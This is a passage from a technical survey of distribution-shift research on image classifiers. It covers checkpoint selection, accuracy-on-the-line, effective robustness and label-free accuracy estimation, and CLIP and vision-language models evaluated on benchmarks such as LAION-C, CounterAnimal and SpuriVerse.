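| The same with experts, trained only to classify | 89.1% | 2.9 points |
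| The same with MESSI's training losses | 90.9% | 1.8 points |

Only the last 1.8 of the 7.1 points come from the new training losses. The backbone and the extra sub-networks provide the rest.

The organisers of the NICO Challenge, a 2022 competition based on NICO++, banned pretrained weights so that models would not see the held-out contexts during pretraining. They retrained the ten leading teams' models to confirm that each had started from random weights, and tested them on private images. The best entries beat the official baselines by a wide margin, but a method that helps a network trained from scratch may add little to a pretrained one.

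### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers must also choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, to use from each training run. They usually take the one with the highest accuracy on validation images from the training domains. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (September 2026) instead kept every checkpoint within 0.5 points of the best validation accuracy, then picked the one whose predicted probabilities best fit the validation labels.

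The rule was developed on PACS and tested on 360 training runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, with five training methods. Accuracy on the held-out domains rose by 0.21 points on average, but the 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.50, so there is no firm evidence of a gain. The interval was calculated as if the 360 runs were independent, although they share only eight held-out domains, so the uncertainty about a new domain is larger. The predicted probabilities improved more clearly than accuracy did.

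Accuracy changed much more in individual runs than on average. The new rule lowered it by at least one point in 76 of the 540 runs, a total that includes the runs on PACS. A researcher who looked at test accuracy before choosing a checkpoint could exploit this variation.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the training domains can always find the best checkpoint. If two checkpoints classify an image differently, we can imagine two test domains that contain only that image, one in which the first checkpoint is correct and one in which the second is. The training data would be the same in both cases, so no rule could use it to determine which checkpoint is better.

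Averaging checkpoints may work better than choosing one. In a separate set of 180 runs on Office-Home, an approximation of SWAD reached 62.62%, compared with 60.97% for the new selection rule.

### Checking a claimed gain

A reader can test most claims of improvement with a few questions:

1. Did the researchers run ERM themselves, with the same backbone, pretraining, image augmentation and number of training steps? If their ERM scores below published results for the same network, compare the new method with the published score too.
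2. How many settings did each method get? A search over the new method's settings with fixed ones for ERM is not an equal comparison.
3. Which labels decided the settings, the checkpoint and the seed? If any of them came from the test domain, ERM needs the same help.
4. Is the gain larger than the noise? With three runs per method and a similar spread for both, it should exceed about 2.3 times the standard deviation between seeds.
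5. Does the gain survive without the most favourable dataset or domain? DomainNet's average, for example, includes a domain of quick doodles on which Nguyen and colleagues report 13.4% for ERM. An extra 12 points there would raise the dataset's score by 2 points with no improvement on the other five domains.
6. Does the new method use more computation at test time? If so, give ERM a larger network or an ensemble of the same cost.
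7. How far is the result from an oracle's? A gain of 1.8 points closes 15% of a 12-point gap but 60% of a 3-point one.

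## Whether accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy under shift

A training method can pass all these checks even if its gain comes from better classification in general. Networks that score higher on ordinary test images usually score higher on shifted ones too, and on many benchmarks one score predicts the other almost exactly. Some researchers conclude that raising standard accuracy is enough. Others think the pattern comes from how researchers build and score the benchmarks.

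### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to convolutional networks and transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy under shift against its accuracy on the standard test. For most of the shifts, the points lie close to a straight line.

The line is much straighter after a change of scale. Accuracy stops at 0% and 100%, so a straight line between two accuracies can hold only over a limited range. Miller and colleagues therefore apply the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which sends 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. On this scale, going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. The fitted line is

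$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{shifted}}) = m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{standard}}) + c$$

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the transformed shifted scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test images | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
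| FMoW | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, stopping its training early or using only 1% of the training images moved it along the line relating standard test accuracy to accuracy under shift, but not off it. Networks pretrained on ImageNet also followed the same line as those without pretraining on CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, but a different line on iWildCam. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet shows animals from more viewpoints than camera traps do, whereas satellite images are always taken from above.

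A high $R^2$ partly reflects the wide range of accuracies among the models. If the line has a slope of 1 and most models have a standard accuracy between 57% and 88%, an $R^2$ of 0.996 means a typical error of about one percentage point. Among models between 73% and 77%, the same error would lower $R^2$ to about 0.7. Papers on training methods often claim gains of a point or two, and differences that small are too close to the error for the line to reliably predict which model will be more accurate under shift.

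### Why a line, and where it breaks

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the line appears. Take two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, whose features are normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ of length 1 has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Now let the shift change $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Then

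$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{standard}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

With $d$ features, a random direction $\Delta$ is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, and $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 10,000 features that is 0.01, so every classifier lies near a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

The argument fails if the shift is related to what the classifiers have learned. For example, swapping the backgrounds of cows and camels moves the photos in exactly the direction that a background classifier relies on.

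The relationship between standard and shifted accuracy also fails if the shift changes the shape of the distribution. Adding noise of equal variance to every pixel of CIFAR-10 does this, because real images vary far more in some directions than in others. The fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as the theoretical model predicts.

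Among the real shifts, Camelyon17 is the clearest case where standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy poorly. Networks with 95% standard accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital, and the variation remained after averaging each network's results over ten training runs. One possible cause is dependence between the test images, which are patches from only ten slides. When Miller and colleagues simulated dependence on CIFAR-10 by replacing the test images with altered copies of a few originals, shifted scores became much more variable.

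### Effective robustness

If the line holds, higher shifted accuracy alone doesn't show that a method makes networks more robust. The method may simply have moved them along the line. Effective robustness measures how far a model $f$ lies above it:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = a_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \Phi\bigl(m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{standard}}(f)) + c\bigr)$$

For ImageNetV2, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line with slope $m = 0.946$ and intercept $c = -0.309$ to 50 networks. The line also matches the scores that Recht and colleagues published. It predicts 43.9% for AlexNet, which scored 44.0%, and 72.2% for PNASNet-5, which scored 72.2%.

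A network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet has a probit value of 0.706. The line maps this to $0.946 \times 0.706 - 0.309 = 0.359$, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy under shift of $\Phi(0.359)$, or 64.0%. The table compares three hypothetical networks with the line.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 68% | 64.0% | +4.0 points |
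| B | 85% | 74% | 74.9% | −0.9 points |
| C | 38% | 32% | 27.5% | +4.5 points |

A has more effective robustness than B, but B is still the better choice for someone who has to classify the new photos.

Network C started on the line, with 76% accuracy on the standard test and 64% under shift, and now replaces half of its answers with random guesses. This halves both accuracies, which puts C above the curve that the probit line becomes on an ordinary scale. Miller and colleagues point out this loophole. A paper that claims effective robustness should therefore report both accuracies and include some comparison models with similar standard accuracy.

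The line usually lies below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, and effective robustness does not explain that gap. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt versions without training them on CIFAR-10. These networks lost less accuracy than networks trained on CIFAR-10, but still lost some. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the new images being harder for networks.

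### Estimating shifted accuracy without labels

Fitting the line requires labelled images from the new distribution, which a user may not have. Baek and colleagues found a way round this using agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer. They plotted agreement on shifted images against agreement on standard ones, again on the probit scale. Where accuracies follow a line, agreements follow nearly the same one:

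| Shift | Accuracy: slope, offset | $R^2$ | Agreement: slope, offset | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| FMoW | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |

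In the simplest use, a researcher runs several networks on both sets of images, fits a line to how often pairs of networks agree on each set, and uses that line to predict each network's accuracy under shift from its standard accuracy. For the network with 76% on ImageNet, the agreement line predicts 66.0% on ImageNetV2, 2 points higher than the accuracy line predicts. Baek and colleagues report average errors of at most 2 points for their own estimator on datasets where the agreements follow a line.

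A poor linear fit between agreement on the standard test and agreement under shift is a sign that the estimate is unreliable, as on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The method also needs neural networks. In a test on foggy images, the agreement of random forests and nearest-neighbour models did not follow the same line as their accuracy.

Estimating accuracy under shift from how often networks agree can fail undetected when the networks make the same mistakes. Suppose two networks tell cows from camels only by the background. If the share of animals photographed on their usual background falls from 90% to 10%, the networks' accuracy also falls from 90% to 10%, but they still agree on every photo. Baek and colleagues accept that no method can work on every shift without assumptions. This one assumes that networks that go wrong under shift also start to disagree.

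### From the line to a claim about spurious correlations

Miller and colleagues conclude that if the linear trend between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift holds for the shifts a user expects, the model with the best standard accuracy will also be the best under shift. They argue against working only on standard accuracy, because some shifts show no such trend.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a stronger reading is also common, that harmful spurious correlations must be rare in practice. The reasoning is that a model that relied on them for its standard accuracy should do worse under shift, and models with higher standard accuracy evidently don't.

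The line relating accuracy on the standard test to accuracy under shift only compares models with one another, so it can't show a loss they all share. If every network relies on the same spurious cue to a similar degree, they all lose accuracy under shift, but their points can still fall on a line. Detecting that loss requires comparing the networks with an oracle.

### Wrong labels can reverse the trend

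Accuracy under shift can also fall as accuracy on the standard test rises across models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies mislabelled training images as one cause.

A network that fits every training image also fits the mislabelled ones. It can't fit the wrong labels using the features that determine the true class, so it puts weight on nuisance features, irrelevant details that happen to distinguish the mislabelled images. With more training data, the network uses the true-class features better, and standard accuracy rises. But if the rate of labelling errors stays constant, more data also adds wrong labels to memorise, so the network puts weight on more nuisance features.

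The network's weights on nuisance features do little harm on standard test images, because the features vary independently and their effects largely cancel. Suppose each of $k$ nuisance features has a weight of 0.05 and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.32. Their combined effect on the network's score is typically $0.05 \times 0.32 \times \sqrt{k}$. If a shift moves every feature by 0.25 in the harmful direction, the effects add up to $0.05 \times 0.25 \times k$.

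| Nuisance features with weight | Typical effect on a standard image | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 2.5 |

Suppose a typical image has a score of 1 and the network's answer changes when the score falls below 0. The network with 200 such features then does well on the standard test but misclassifies almost every image after the shift.

Sanyal and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulation with one real feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. However, they chose the direction of the shift after training, to oppose each model's weights. The shift caused by a new camera has no connection to a network's weights, and by the derivation above, a shift in a random direction would have little effect. When Sanyal and colleagues made the shift closer to perpendicular to the weights, the usual positive trend returned.

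Their image experiments are fairer tests because the shift does not depend on the trained network. On a version of Colored MNIST, networks with higher standard accuracy tended to have higher accuracy under shift when few labels were wrong, but lower accuracy under shift when many were. For FMoW, they used five classes, linked each to certain regions in 90% of the training images, and trained about 400 networks. They measured accuracy under shift on the official test set of later images.

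| Training on FMoW | Trend between standard and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added label noise, all images fitted | Positive |
| Label noise, all images fitted | Negative |
| Label noise, not all images fitted | Positive but weaker |
| Label noise, no link between class and region | Almost none |

The reversal thus required wrong labels, a spurious correlation and a network that memorises. The noise was extreme, with a probability of 0.5 for each label. These results show that the trend can reverse on real images, but are little evidence that it does so when only a few per cent of labels are wrong.

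### Do the benchmarks contain the shift?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that if accuracy under a benchmark's shift correlates strongly and positively with standard test accuracy, the benchmark does not contain the harmful shift it is meant to test.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), a forerunner of that paper, states the condition in words. The link between the class and a feature that does not cause it must reverse in the test data, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough. On benchmarks with such a reversal, standard and shifted accuracy are not strongly positively correlated.

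As with the colours in Colored MNIST, a small change in how often the background matches the animal does not reverse the classifiers' ranking. If the background matches in 88% of new photos of cows and camels, the background classifier still beats the shape classifier, which is right 85% of the time. Higher standard accuracy therefore still goes with higher accuracy under shift.

Only a few of the leading datasets passed the audit by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues. The audit drew on the DomainBed and WILDS collections, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*. Colored MNIST clearly meets the condition because its test domain reverses the link between colour and label, as *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) notes. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions such as a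 pandemic.

The lack of a linear relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift does not prove that a benchmark is well specified. Camelyon17 shows no clear linear relationship, but scores from ten slides may scatter for reasons unrelated to spurious correlations.

Whether a linear relationship between standard and shifted accuracy counts as a fault in a benchmark depends on the benchmark's purpose. If a park wants to know how well a classifier will do at new cameras, finding this relationship on iWildCam is useful. But a benchmark where spurious correlations still help under shift is the wrong test for a method meant to remove them, and good results from empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on that benchmark aren't evidence against the method.

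### Subsets where better models do worse

Even where the whole test set shows a line, part of it may not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues search for such parts with a procedure called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and record each one's standard accuracy.
2. Record which models classify each shifted image correctly.
3. Give every shifted image a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy on the weighted images as negative as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight near the desired subset size.
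4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

The table lists the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

| Shifted test set | Models | Images | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photos from LabelMe | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
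| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, one camera | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Across all the chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on the standard test and accuracy under shift is 0.85. It is −0.99 on a selected subset of 30,000 X-rays and still negative, at −0.46, on one of 55,000. According to the paper, such subsets sometimes cover more than half of the test set, but only the chest X-ray results support this.

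A search this flexible could find negative correlations by chance. Suppose there were only 50 models, and their standard accuracy was unrelated to whether they classified any given X-ray correctly. About 8% of the images, or nearly 6,000, would still show a correlation below −0.2. Combining those images would produce a subset with a strongly negative trend, but the trend would disappear on new models.

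Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by using 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% for the reported results. Because two ResNets tend to make similar mistakes, they also repeated the test with no family of networks appearing in both the search and the final check. On the chest X-rays the correlation became weaker, but the conclusion held. Random subsets kept the usual positive trend. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the large subsets.

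Their size is harder to interpret. Here are three imaginary models with standard accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, tested on 1,000 shifted images:

| Shifted images | Number | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 67.5% | 75% |
| Group A | 700 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Group B | 300 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Group B and 300 easy images from A | 600 | 80% | 75% | 70% |

The overall trend is positive and hides the negative trend in group B. The last row combines group B with 300 images that every model classifies correctly. This larger subset covers 60% of the test set and its trend is still perfectly negative, even though the added images are no harder for the better models. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. The 55,000 X-rays may also include many that hardly affect the trend, so it would be useful to report the slope as well as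 the subset's size.

Wrong test labels could also produce a negative trend that carries over to new models. In a task with two answers, a model that is right about 90% of patients matches a wrong label only 10% of the time, and a worse model matches it more often. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the correlation is usually near zero on the images that models misclassify most. But there can't be much of a trend in either direction on images that nearly every model gets wrong. The correlation was also between −0.30 and −0.44 for the hardest 2,500 to 10,000 X-rays.

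Their tests of vision-language models, which learn from images and text, are better evidence that wrong labels don't explain the result. When tested without training on these datasets, the models that did better on the standard images also did better on the selected ones, with correlations of 0.84 on Terra Incognita and 0.62 on VLCS. If wrong labels were the cause, the better models should have done worse on the selected images here too.

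The held-out models are still tested on the same images that the search selected. A stronger test would derive a rule for subset membership from half of the patients or cameras and apply it to the other half. So far the subsets have no clear description. Among the selected X-rays, 68% carry the label "Pleural Other", against 61% of the full set, and the automatic descriptions of the photo subsets were inconsistent. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the overall trend "is often" an artefact of mixing different images, but in the conference version they weakened this to "can be", which fits the evidence better.

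### Generative classifiers

Most networks in these experiments learn $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of a class given an image. A generative classifier instead learns $P(x \mid y)$, what images of each class look like, and picks the class with the largest $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$. Li, Kumar and Pathak report in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (December 2025) that such classifiers beat ordinary ones on five image and text benchmarks with distribution shifts.

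The proposed reason is that a model of the whole image has to represent the animal as well as the background, whereas ordinary training gains little from further cues once using the background has removed most of the loss. In an image of a cow on sand, for example, the background might favour "camel" by 9 to 1. A shape cue that is 85% reliable favours "cow" by only 5.7 to 1, so a generative classifier with these two cues still predicts "camel". With a second, independent shape cue of the same strength, the two shape cues together favour "cow" by 32 to 1, which outweighs the background. Modelling every feature therefore helps when the object's cues are jointly stronger than the spurious one. It would not solve Colored MNIST, where colour is better evidence than shape.

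To count as effective robustness, the gain must remain when generative and ordinary classifiers have the same standard accuracy and the same pretraining.

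## Testing models trained on web-scale data

Matching the pretraining of two models is hard when one has learned from hundreds of millions of unsorted web images. Most of the benchmarks described so far also depend on knowing what the training set lacks, such as certain cameras, hospitals or drawing styles, and this is often unknown for a web-trained model. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made the problem pressing.

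### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder $f_I$, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder $f_T$, which does the same for a sentence. OpenAI trained them together on about 400 million captioned web images. At each step, the encoders process a large batch of image-caption pairs, and the loss falls as each image's vector gets closer to its own caption's vector relative to the vectors of the other captions in the batch.

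This training involves no list of classes. To classify photos, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a cow", and the text encoder turns it into a vector $t_y$. Huang and colleagues give the probability of class $y$ for an image $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\cos(f_I(x), t_y)/\gamma\bigr)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\bigl(\cos(f_I(x), t_{y'})/\gamma\bigr)}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity and $\gamma$ is a temperature that CLIP learns in training. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a similarity of 0.28 for "cow" and 0.25 for "camel" gives odds of $e^3$, or about 20 to 1, in favour of cow.

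Researchers could therefore test CLIP on ImageNet's classes without training it on ImageNet. The table compares the scores of one 2021 CLIP model with those that *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) lists for a network trained on ImageNet.

| Test set | ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2% | 66.7% |
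| ImageNetV2 | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.6% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 39.8% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 4.5% | 47.9% |

CLIP is 10 points worse than the ResNet on the standard test but 18 points better on sketches and 34 points better on ImageNet-R. Among earlier networks, lower standard accuracy had nearly always meant lower accuracy under shift. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 predicts 65.4% for the ResNet, almost exactly its score. It predicts 54.0% for CLIP, which scores 6.9 points higher, and this gap is CLIP's effective robustness. The difference on ImageNet-A is less informative because that dataset contains only photos that a ResNet had misclassified.

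### Are drawings a shift for CLIP?

One explanation for these results is that CLIP had seen plenty of drawings in training. This is simpler than the conclusion many researchers drew, that CLIP generalises to kinds of image it has never seen. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training images, so researchers study the question by training their own CLIP models on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images.

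"Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?" tested whether near-duplicates of the test images in the training data explained CLIP's scores. It removed LAION images that closely resembled test images until the rest were about as dissimilar to the test sets as ImageNet's training images are. CLIP's accuracy fell by only 11% on ImageNet-Sketch and 6% on ImageNet-R, in relative terms. However, the training set still contained millions of other sketches.

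Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole domain instead. They started from a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates, which has about 200 million images, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They labelled 19,000 of its images, and 1,000 from each of twelve test sets, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, as photos do. Renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, have flat or simplified textures.
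2. They trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled LAION images. They accepted an image as natural or as a rendition only above a confidence threshold that gave 98% precision on validation images.
3. They used these classifiers to extract LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.
4. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, because several, including ImageNet-R, had at least 5% of their images from the wrong domain.

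At least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. In the 2023 study's version of LAION, which excluded look-alikes of the test images, at least 6.4% of the images were still renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

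| Training images | Share of renditions | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | Almost none | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 23% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| The same, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 28% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | About 8% to 14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it is trained without them. Its accuracy on natural images doesn't fall, so the loss isn't explained by the model learning less overall. The relative loss is about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it would persist at the scale of the original CLIP.

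On the uncleaned test sets, the model trained on LAION-Natural scored 22.0% on renditions, compared with 40.7% for the model trained on random images. Stray photos among the drawings had made the loss of accuracy look smaller than it was. The true loss may be larger still, because LAION-Natural may itself contain some drawings. The "natural" classifier had 95% precision on fresh labelled images, so up to about 3 million images in LAION-Natural may not be clearly natural.

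Drawings in CLIP's training data explain much of its lead on drawings, but not its lead on unusual photos. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" (OOD means out-of-distribution). On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photos, the model trained without renditions had about the same effective robustness as the others. A model also learns something about drawings from photos, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes.

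ImageNet-Sketch therefore tests the two kinds of model under different distribution shifts. For a network trained on ImageNet, which contains almost no sketches, the shift is close to NICO's compositional bias setting. For CLIP, it is closer to the proportional bias setting, since sketches are a minority of its training images and all of the test images.

### A style seen only with other classes

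Web data may contain sketches of many things but none of a particular class. To study this case, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of data. They combined captioned ImageNet photos with DomainNet's clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles and sketches, keeping the total number of images similar across mixtures. They divided the classes into two sets. All the models below were trained on photos of every class and tested only on sketches of classes in the second set.

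| Added to the photos | Accuracy on sketches of the second set |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of the first set | 19.2% |
| Other styles | 30.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of the first set | 28.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of both sets | 44.3% |

Training on other styles closes 43% of the gap between the model trained on photos and the one that had seen sketches of the test classes. Adding sketches of the first set of classes does not help. This mixture is a case of NICO's adversarial bias, because sketches appear in training only with the first set and a model can learn that a sketch never shows a test class.

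To test this explanation, Kempf and colleagues replaced the sketches in the first set with sketches of things that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them. The replacement sketches came from a different dataset, ImageNet-Sketch, so their variety may also have contributed.

Doodles were an exception. Models that had not seen doodles of the test classes did badly on them whatever the training mixture, and Kempf and colleagues found that these models used few of the same internal features for doodles and other styles. Training on diverse domains therefore helps only if the new domain has enough in common with the training domains.

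### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

If the web already contains sketches, blur and compression, a benchmark builder can look for image changes that the web doesn't contain. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions and applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photos. They merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog" and "boat", so that people could take the same test. Nineteen people took it, viewing each picture for 2.5 seconds.

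| Distortion | Best model | Best person | One model after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures with matching colours | 53.6% | 58.0% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 93.6% |
| Shifted strips and colours ("glitched") | 78.2% | 78.7% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 97.8% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 89.8% |
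| Pasted patches of other photos ("stickers") | 53.4% | 35.7% | 67.4% |

The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% accuracy. The best person averaged 55.2%, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and a ResNet-50 19.9%. Random guessing would give about 6%. EVA's lead over people comes almost entirely from the last three distortions.

The last column gives an approximate oracle for a CLIP model trained on LAION. Its average rose from 57.2% to 87.7% after training on 336,000 distorted images, so roughly 30 points of its original shortfall came from unfamiliarity with the distortions rather than missing information.

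Li and colleagues don't count how often such distortions occur online. They show that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is in CLIP's features, with a distance of about 70 compared with 40, and that models classify its images less accurately. Both results could also arise because the new distortions destroy more of each picture.

Model failure also influenced the design. Li and colleagues chose the distortions after simpler ones proved too easy in trial runs, and they set the highest strength so that either people or a mid-sized transformer did no better than guessing. The average score therefore depends partly on these choices, but comparisons with people and with the retrained model are still useful.

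A model can also score well for an undesirable reason. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models classify these pictures by the background still visible around it.

### CounterAnimal: backgrounds that mislead CLIP

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, a dataset covering 45 of ImageNet's animal classes, to test this reliance on background. They argue that existing test sets target the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet and may miss CLIP's own. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CounterAnimal's photos come from iNaturalist, and people removed the unclear ones. Each class has a common group of photos, showing the animal in its typical habitat, and an uncommon group, showing it in a less typical setting, such as polar bears on grass.

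According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), all the CLIP models from the original study are more than 5 percentage points less accurate on images with uncommon backgrounds than on images with common ones. Wang and colleagues report that the backgrounds mislead CLIP models of different designs and training sets but have little influence on networks trained on ImageNet. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem.

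The comparison with ImageNet networks may be unfair to CLIP. *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025), a set of reading notes on the study, describes the common group as photos that CLIP classifies correctly and the uncommon group as photos with backgrounds where CLIP is likely to fail. If that description is right, CounterAnimal was selected against CLIP, just as ImageNet-A was selected against an ImageNet network, and CLIP's drop in accuracy will look too large beside that of an ImageNet network.

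The groups also differ in more than background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* used OCCAM, a method that isolates the animal from its background, and two of the CLIP models still dropped by about 10 and 6 points, so something other than the background must contribute. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to changes of viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. It also introduces another benchmark, COVAR, which varies these factors for every class, and tests 18 CLIP models on it.

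Other evidence complicates the claim that CLIP is especially prone to spurious correlations. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to them than linear classifiers. CLIP did much worse on ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and on images that contain writing. Ambiguous names cause errors because CLIP classifies by text, whereas a network trained on labelled photos of cranes doesn't rely on the meaning of the word.

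### SpuriVerse: questions that GPT-4o got wrong

More recent models answer questions about images in words. Nobody can list everything that usually occurs together in their training data, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from a model's errors. GPT-4o had answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images incorrectly. When prompted, it flagged 1,717 of these errors as coming from spurious correlations, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those. In one example, an umbrella makes a model answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is shining.

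For each of the 194 questions, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. Yang and colleagues kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models was 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. They tested 15 models, the newest being o3 and o4-mini from April 2025.

| Model | The 124 original images | Generated images with the misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
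|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The best score on the original images, 37.9%, is below chance, but it is weak evidence of how often models rely on spurious correlations. Every question includes a wrong answer that GPT-4o had already chosen, so models that make similar errors should score below chance. With 124 questions, the score also has a 95% margin of error of ±8.5 points.

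GPT-4o's scores show how strong the selection effect is. Its accuracy is 15.3% on the original images, which it had previously failed on, and 47.0% on newly generated images with the same misleading features. Some of this rise is because the generated images are simpler.

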